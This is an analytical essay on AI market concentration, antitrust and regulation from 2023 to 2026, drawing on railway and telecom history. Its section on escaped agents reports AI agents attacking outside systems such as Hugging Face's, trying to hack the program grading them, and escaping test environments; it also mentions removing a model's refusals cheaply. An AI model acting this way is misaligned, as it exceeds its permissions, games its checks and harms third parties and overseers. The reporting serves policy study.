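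This advice applies only to market power. Goldstein and Salib want governments to regulate the risks of bioweapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. They also describe a future in which four competing AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at profit margins of about 1 percent. These companies would lack market power, but lobbying grows with revenue, so they could still have considerable political influence. Competition between models therefore does not resolve Narechania and Sitaraman's concern about politics.

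Jonathan Barnett, a law professor, opposes early antitrust action more broadly. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), he compares regulators who investigate AI partnerships before any harm appears to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for future crimes. He argues that leaders in digital markets often lose their position suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone. He considers partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers a sensible division of labour, in which the large companies supply money and computers and the developers supply expertise. Developers usually work with several large companies, which makes it harder for any one of those companies to shut out competitors. His 2024 paper, *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, finds that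 capable newcomers can generally obtain funding, chips and cloud computing. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* adds that OpenAI, rather than an established technology giant, leads in consumer AI.

Some of Barnett's examples show less than he claims. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, but the share using Instagram, which belongs to the same company, rose from 52 to 62 percent. Microsoft lost market share in office software mainly to Google. A market leader can be displaced while the largest companies still dominate the industry. Barnett also supports some early action, since he wants courts or legislatures to strengthen copyright protection against AI developers now.

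### What late 2026 shows

Open-weight models offer a direct test of fast following. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and reports an Epoch AI average of about four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Goldstein and Salib's estimate of six months has held up well.

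By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But each new generation of closed models has so far reopened the gap.

Customers are using open models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that recent Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic grow so fast. They report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes twice as much text a day as OpenAI's service for developers did at the end of March. But Anthropic's annualised revenue still passed $65 billion, which means many customers will pay more for the best model.

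Prices have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. A monopolist could also cut prices as its costs fell, but it would have little reason to pass on so much of the saving.

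Evidence on unreleased models suggests the opposite. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Raschka's 93-day figure compares only products on sale, so it understates the leading companies' advantage. These companies can also use withheld models in their own research, which gives them increasing returns that do not depend on customers. Fast followers would then keep the price of older capabilities low without catching up with the leaders.

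### If the boom ends in a bust

The current competition also depends on investors' money. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes such consolidation after the railway panic of 1873 and again after the telecoms crash of 2000–03, when Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors.

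According to Fortune (2026), investors until recently thought AI was safer than the railways because Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon paid for much of the construction from their own profits. They also assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn much less, could always raise money. If they could not, the start-ups would suffer first and their richest backers would be the obvious buyers, which fits Wheeler's argument.

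AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq index dropped 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). These falls do not yet test Wheeler's prediction, because they are not a wave of bankruptcies like the one that consolidated the railways.

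Kshirsagar thinks an AI bust would leave less behind than earlier busts did. Farmers, factories and internet companies went on using track, power stations and fibre for decades after investors lost their money. AI chips last one to three years, so a newcomer could not build a competitive business from a bankrupt company's old chips. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects a crash more like the fibre bust, and thinks it could give utilities and infrastructure funds cheap assets for the next phase of growth. Both may be right about different assets, since a data centre's building and power connection outlast its chips by many years.

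A bust can also make reform easier. The collapse of Insull's electricity group, for example, made it easier to break up the utility holding companies. Wheeler's argument is strongest for measures that must stop a takeover before it happens, because Congress can still tax, regulate or split up the combined company afterwards.

### What carries over from history

The short life of chips makes it easier to change a technical standard later, because companies constantly replace their equipment. If a government required a new safety feature in every chip sold, and companies replaced a third of their chips each year, the whole stock would have it after three years. The Australian colonies had no such turnover to help them standardize their railway gauges. But the short life of chips also makes public purchase less attractive. A government that bought a railway acquired track that would earn money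 for decades, while one that bought an AI company would acquire chips it soon had to replace and researchers who could leave.

AI companies may also be able to keep more of the value that their customers create. Kshirsagar points out that railways could not see which farms were profitable and did not run farms themselves, and that regulators eventually limited their rates. An AI company can see how customers use its models, sell competing applications and set its own prices. But the limits on railway rates took nearly twenty years to become effective, so they are an example of regulation that worked late. Kshirsagar also argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the AI developers they finance. Barnett's view that developers work with several backers gained support in February 2026, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, joined OpenAI's $110 billion funding round.

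Unlike a railway, a trained model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost. Once the weights are public, competitors can use copies too, but no government can take them back. Copying could also make an AI company simpler to break up than a telephone company. AT&T's seven successors each received the wires in one region, while a court could give each part of an AI company a complete copy of its models. Those parts would still have to compete for the same staff and computing power.

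Foreign competition constrains AI policy more than it constrained railway or electricity policy. A country that capped rail fares did not lose its freight traffic to a foreign railway, but AI companies can serve customers from abroad, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. A government may therefore worry that strict rules on its own companies would help foreign ones. That worry may stop it from acting in any given year, but it does not close the option permanently, because a treaty or a change in relations could remove the worry.

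The largest difference may be speed. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every forecaster in it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

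Legislatures have rarely moved that fast. Parliament could act within weeks of the Armagh disaster only because railway inspectors had already worked out what to require. If the forecasts are right, most of the measures that can pass in time already exist in draft. The forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and the forecast date moved so much in one update that it could move again. But a government that waits for the forecasters to agree may run out of time to prepare.

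### Whether AI could make power permanent

In all the historical cases, the technology could not stop a later government from changing its mind. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI might do so. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) is about effects that could easily have turned out differently but would then last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future. This category is broader than lock-in because it includes cases where rulers could change course but never want to. MacAskill assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, will probably arrive within our lifetimes and bring very rapid technological change.

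Four of the mechanisms he describes would give people more control over the future:

- **AI-enforced institutions.** A dominant state could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and put it in charge of military and police robots. Copies of the original in several places would protect it from destruction. Officials could also reload the original to check whether its successors had drifted, as if the Supreme Court could consult James Madison. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way.
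- **Immortality.** Death has always removed rulers eventually. A digital mind would not age, and a dictator who could copy himself could fill the government and army with copies.
- **Designed successors.** New generations have often rejected their parents' values. People who could choose the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of their own children, could prevent this. A regime would not need to watch citizens whom it had designed to be loyal.
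- **Self-modification.** People might alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable, and then keep both the belief and their power.

Three others would remove the disruptions that have usually brought down powerful groups:

- **Technological maturity.** Once people had invented nearly everything there was to invent, no new technology would upset the existing order. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes.
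- **Global concentration of power.** A single world government or dominant country would face no outside competitor to defeat it or show that another system worked better.
- **Strong defence.** If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, whoever held it first could keep it. MacAskill thinks this could apply to star systems in particular, so the rules for dividing them up might matter for a very long time.

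These developments would not all have to be in place at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can hold power for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. The argument depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving ten periods is about 35 percent and keeps falling after that. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81 percent. Longer periods are therefore not enough unless the risk in each one also falls.

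MacAskill argues that the effects of present choices could last even though history has always been in flux. Past change does not guarantee future change, he says, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles. The mechanisms he describes could also weaken the causes of gradual change that Mahoney and Thelen identify. An AGI that interpreted and enforced a constitution could close many of the gaps that let opponents bend a rule, and it would not need a coalition of supporters.

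That reply works only if the enforcing AGI keeps its original goals while it learns and inspectors can read those goals from its internal workings. Developers cannot yet reliably ensure either, though MacAskill expects future research to make the second possible. The original AGI would also have to guess what the constitution's writers would have wanted for technologies invented after they wrote it, which could start a new kind of drift. The immortality and self-modification mechanisms matter for politics only if the people who use them already hold power.

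MacAskill's argument gives a reason to act early that has little to do with market share. A company with a small share of AI sales could be dangerous if its models ran an army, while a dominant chatbot seller might pose no such threat. The argument also gives governments a reason to be careful about what they adopt early, because a mistaken law can usually be repealed, but not if an AGI has been built to enforce it indefinitely.

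## AI regulation and market concentration, 2023 to 2026

Legislators began to focus on general-purpose AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The leading developers' revenue has since grown to tens of billions of dollars a year, so the period offers an early test of the claim that policy options narrow as an industry grows. The test is imperfect because concentration varies widely between layers of the industry, and open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the best closed ones. Still, if growth were closing options quickly, measures that could pass in 2024 should no longer have been able to pass by 2026.

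### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, a bill covering AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and the state attorney general could have sued violators.

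OpenAI, Google, Meta and leading Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recounts that Anthropic first opposed it and then gave a hedged endorsement, saying it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs. The sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had already dropped a proposed new state agency from it and limited the attorney general's power to sue companies before they had caused harm.

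Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and size, although a smaller specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that this might give the public a false sense of security. This objection is a version of the Collingridge argument, that the state did not yet know what to regulate. Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He asked a group of academics to advise him, and they reported in June 2025.

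California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047. The new law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing dangerous models. Freitas-Groff found the same pattern in Congress, where failed bills often passed later in a weaker form.

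New York followed a similar course within a single bill, the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to remove the ban, bring the text closer to California's law and cut the highest fine to $3 million. In exchange, New York got a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and a new office to oversee developers. Illinois passed a law, SB 315, in early 2026. Anthropic supported all three state laws, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft designs before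 they may fly.

The fines show how mild the state laws are. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, a rate Anthropic passed in 2026, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Publicity and the loss of customers' trust are probably stronger sanctions, but they depend on people reading what the companies publish.

### Pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that opponents feared for children's safety online. Many Republican state officials also objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, congressional leaders tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill but gave up.

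President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Because a president cannot repeal a state law, the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it threatened states that had "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal move of this kind since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

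A more serious attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

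State AI laws were still in place in December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe have become more likely.

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules came closer than anything else from 2023 to 2026 to ruling out a whole class of measures. It would have blocked the states' rules before Congress had a federal standard to replace them. The moratorium would also have been early action, though people who urge governments to act early seldom count laws like it.

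Trump also came to accept a modest federal rule. He shelved an executive order on frontier models in May 2026 and signed a reduced version less than two weeks later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that aides persuaded him the administration could not delay a framework indefinitely. The final order gives the federal government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their release, down from 90 in the earlier text. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines that blueprint provision by provision.

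### The European Union

The EU acted earlier than the United States, but its AI Act nearly left out binding duties on general-purpose models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead. The final agreement that December kept the duties. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

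The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began a year later. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards were late. The proposal did not change the date when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models would begin.

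Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). For a provider with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, roughly two thousand times California's maximum for a violation.

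The European Commission may soon use its powers under the AI Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and testing. If they are right, the legislators of 2023 wrote a law that covers products but misses accidents inside the laboratory, much as the American telecoms law of 1996 missed the internet. Even so, the early statute gave the Commission a reserved power, so it did not need a new legislative majority to respond to the incidents.

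### After the agents escaped

In the summer of 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to touch, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. OpenAI described the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and also disclosed preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Anthropic and Meta reported lesser incidents of their own.

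At the end of July more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Early in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 9 September the company's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory national rules tied to what models can do, and said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

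A few days later came the most detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed what misaligned agents can do in numbers. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
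- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need legal help from governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also says he would have opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from the extra months. Today's models show many of the failures that researchers want to study, and he thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By that reasoning, a delay has only recently become worthwhile. This view is convenient for his company, which used the intervening years to become a leading AI developer.

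*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The article added that Altman said pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded favourably. Agreeing on how to slow down proved harder. By October Altman was taking his staff through three industry proposals, and according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, the company was likely to find it difficult to get every frontier developer behind one of them.

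The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets out four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

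The accord could make a statute look unnecessary, just as AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment made stronger measures look unnecessary in 1913. It could also make a statute easier to write, since the companies have accepted outside audits in principle and the text leaves open the possibility that Congress will turn the measures into law. Voluntary rules for the American electricity grid helped later legislators in the same way.

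### The request for an antitrust exemption

Some of the coordination that Amodei wants is risky under American antitrust law. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output or fix prices as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing a method for testing models would probably fall under the rule of reason, while a promise by four companies not to release better models for six months looks much more like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, that the law might prevent it.

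Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down and so reduced the value of the customers' subscriptions. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Because public promises to slow down are now evidence in court, other companies have a reason to say less.

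The idea of an exemption predates the September essays. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Others have proposed smaller steps. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggests that Congress could copy its existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, or that the antitrust agencies could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls for a targeted measure for security, because American companies do not cooperate to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models' abilities. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether existing law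 can already tell narrow safety cooperation from a cartel.

AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption drew criticism from both sides of American politics. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though he called this a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was describing the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On the anti-monopoly left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

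Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's account of the danger but objects to his remedy, because Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public. A shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as a model, matter only because the government can punish a bank. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) partly addresses this objection. Evaluators from the nonprofit METR now work inside the company and can publish without its veto, although it can require narrow redactions. They still cannot fine the company or halt a training run.

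The southern American railways of 1886 suggest that both camps have a point. Their cartel made the change of gauge possible but kept the savings from customers. An antitrust exemption limited to named safety measures, with a government official present and no discussion of prices or release dates, would keep most of the benefit. It would not cover a general slowdown, which is what Amodei most wants and what looks most like a cartel. If a government ordered the slowdown, the companies would need no exemption to comply.

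### Inquiries, an election and two declarations

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI without a new statute, using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which dates from 1938. This is conversion of the kind that ended AT&T's ban on other companies' telephones. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

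The November elections gave the Democrats a victory in Congress but did not immediately change any rule. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a safety bill since before the election, but they disagreed about how far it should go. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the bill as the most likely route to a law that year. Amodei tried to influence the next attempt with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing.

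Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, though he cannot require them to do so, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions,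 is narrower than either initiative and may matter more.

### Political money

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections in the same years. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It wants a single national framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

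Those figures date from before most of the 2026 campaign. Spending on direct federal lobbying is much smaller. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying across all its interests, not only AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

Congress did not pass the pre-emption law that the super PAC Leading the Future wanted, even though Leading the Future and Meta together had over nine times Anthropic's $20 million. One reason may be that the companies want different rules, so their lobbying partly cancels out, as in Cowgill and colleagues' model. Candidates may also have changed position for fear that the money would be spent against them, and a count of bills would not show this.

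### Did the options narrow?

The table sorts the episodes into four groups. A closing means that governments became clearly less likely to adopt some measure. Near misses include both measures that would have narrowed governments' options and measures that would have widened them. A reopening means that a rejected or shelved measure came back, even if only onto the agenda.

| Episode | Result by early December 2026 | Code |
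|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Passed by the legislature, vetoed | Near miss |
| Ten-year moratorium on state rules, July 2025 | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 | Near miss |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Disclosure rules enacted, audits and release ban left out | Reopening |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Signed without its release ban | Near miss |
| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | State laws still stand | No change |
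| Executive order on early access, June 2026 | Signed after being shelved, with 30 days instead of 90 | Reopening |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | A draft | No change |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | Began on schedule | No change |
| Companies' calls for binding federal rules, from June 2026 | No statute yet | Reopening |
| Antitrust exemption, 2026 | Opposed by the administration | Near miss |
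| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No change |
| FTC and EU inquiries, autumn 2026 | Existing powers in use | No change |
| Midterm elections, November 2026 | A federal standard somewhat likelier | No change |
| Paris Call and UN call, November 2026 | No binding duties | No change |

None of the fourteen is a closing, unless weakened measures count. If a weakened law removes the demand for a strong one, then SB 53, the RAISE Act and the order on early access each closed off a stronger version.

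On a pessimistic reading, delay has left only the options that leading companies accept. The measures that became law support this reading. Anthropic backed the state laws in their milder forms, and the companies signed the accord. Amodei's five elements leave out liability for damage, the threat in SB 1047 that the companies most disliked. Samuel Insull also got the kind of regulation he had asked for.

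The agenda in late 2026 is harder to fit to that reading. California dropped compulsory audits from its law in 2025, but a bipartisan federal draft included them nine months later. Developers that had fought SB 1047 or hedged on it were asking Congress for mandatory rules by 2026, and the companies did not choose the subpoenas or the European investigations. It seems more likely that incidents reopened options, as disasters did for railway brakes and the electricity grid. But incidents don't explain all of the change, because OpenAI's blueprint, Amodei's call for aviation-style rules and Trump's order on early access all date from June, before the September rush. None of these is a statute, and if attention fades as it did after most referendums, Congress may end up with little more than the accord.

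This period is too short to show how long any of this will last, since the oldest of these laws has been in force for little more than two years. The causes are also impossible to separate, because models became more capable, agents escaped, companies grew richer and voters changed Congress within the same few months, and a president who dislikes most AI rules held office for nearly all of 2025 and 2026. Federal inaction in that time may reflect only one administration's preferences, in which case it could end in January 2029 regardless of the industry's size.

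The episodes also provide almost no evidence about ownership, because every measure in the table concerns how developers behave, what they disclose or who may regulate them. No legislature came close to a vote on breaking up an AI company, buying one or separating cloud computing from model development, so the structural remedies that took decades to arrive in the older industries remain untested in AI.

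## AI safety interventions that get harder with delay

Governments could often reform railways and telephone networks decades late because the track and wires stayed in place. Some AI safety measures get harder with delay because, by the time a government acts, thousands of people may have copied a model or two companies may have merged their research teams. In *The Closing Window*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group worried about human extinction from AI), Peter Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

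The ratings are his own judgement. The usual case for early action depends on the political influence of AI companies, but he puts that influence in the reversible group. The almost irreversible group consists of technical events, such as the release of a dangerous model. Of the five measures below, only limits on open-weight models directly concern such an event.

### Limits on open-weight models

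A limit on open-weight models would require developers to test a model before publishing its weights and would let a regulator refuse or delay publication if the model exceeded a set level of danger. Developers could still sell access to the model through their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off the customers responsible.

Publishing a model's weights permanently removes control over them. According to Peter Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a fast home connection can copy in a little over two hours. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Safeguards can also be removed. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

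A government that waits a year to restrict open-weight models can no longer control the ones published that year, though it can still restrict later ones. How much this matters depends on what other models are available. If another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later, stopping one release delays public access to that capability by four months. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, an American limit alone would do very little to delay access to the most capable ones.

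The closest historical case to an irreversible AI release is AT&T's 1956 patent settlement, which nobody could undo and which helped outside inventors. The danger was different, because a free transistor patent did not help anyone attack a hospital's computers, but the settlement shows that an irreversible release can be beneficial.

One argument against haste is that a strict limit on open models would weaken competition, and so strengthen the concentration that worries many of the people who want early rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restrictions for the time being and asked the government to build up its ability to monitor open models. That advice made sense for the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models improve,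 because the government can apply what it learns only to models that haven't been published yet.

A reserved power to refuse individual models suits this case better than a general ban, because a regulator could examine each model near the frontier and leave the rest alone. The level of danger that triggers a refusal should be easy to change. Existing rules differ in how easily they can be changed. Kolt and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act is hard to amend but lets officials update some of its provisions and standards, while the 2023 US executive order on AI lasted only until a new president revoked it in January 2025.

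The United States has never had a rule of this kind. In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, introduced an export control on model weights, but it covered only certain closed models. The government never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026.

### Verification features in chips

Governments could also check how companies use AI through features built into the chips. The simplest verifies location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

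Other features would do more, but they are much further off. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of the training it had done, or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence. The survey finds that the mechanisms ready for use mostly provide monitoring or paperwork, while those a treaty would most need are still being researched. For example, the secure areas in Nvidia's H100 chip can be used to verify work on a single chip, but a frontier training run uses thousands of chips together.

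A feature that needs new hardware can't reach chips already sold. How much that matters depends on how fast the total stock grows. If total computing power multiplies by g each year and no chips wear out, the chips sold before the requirement began make up 1/gᵗ of it after t years. If it triples each year, their share is a third after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate the older chips' share shrinks slightly faster.

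| Yearly growth of the stock | Older chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (a slump) | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |
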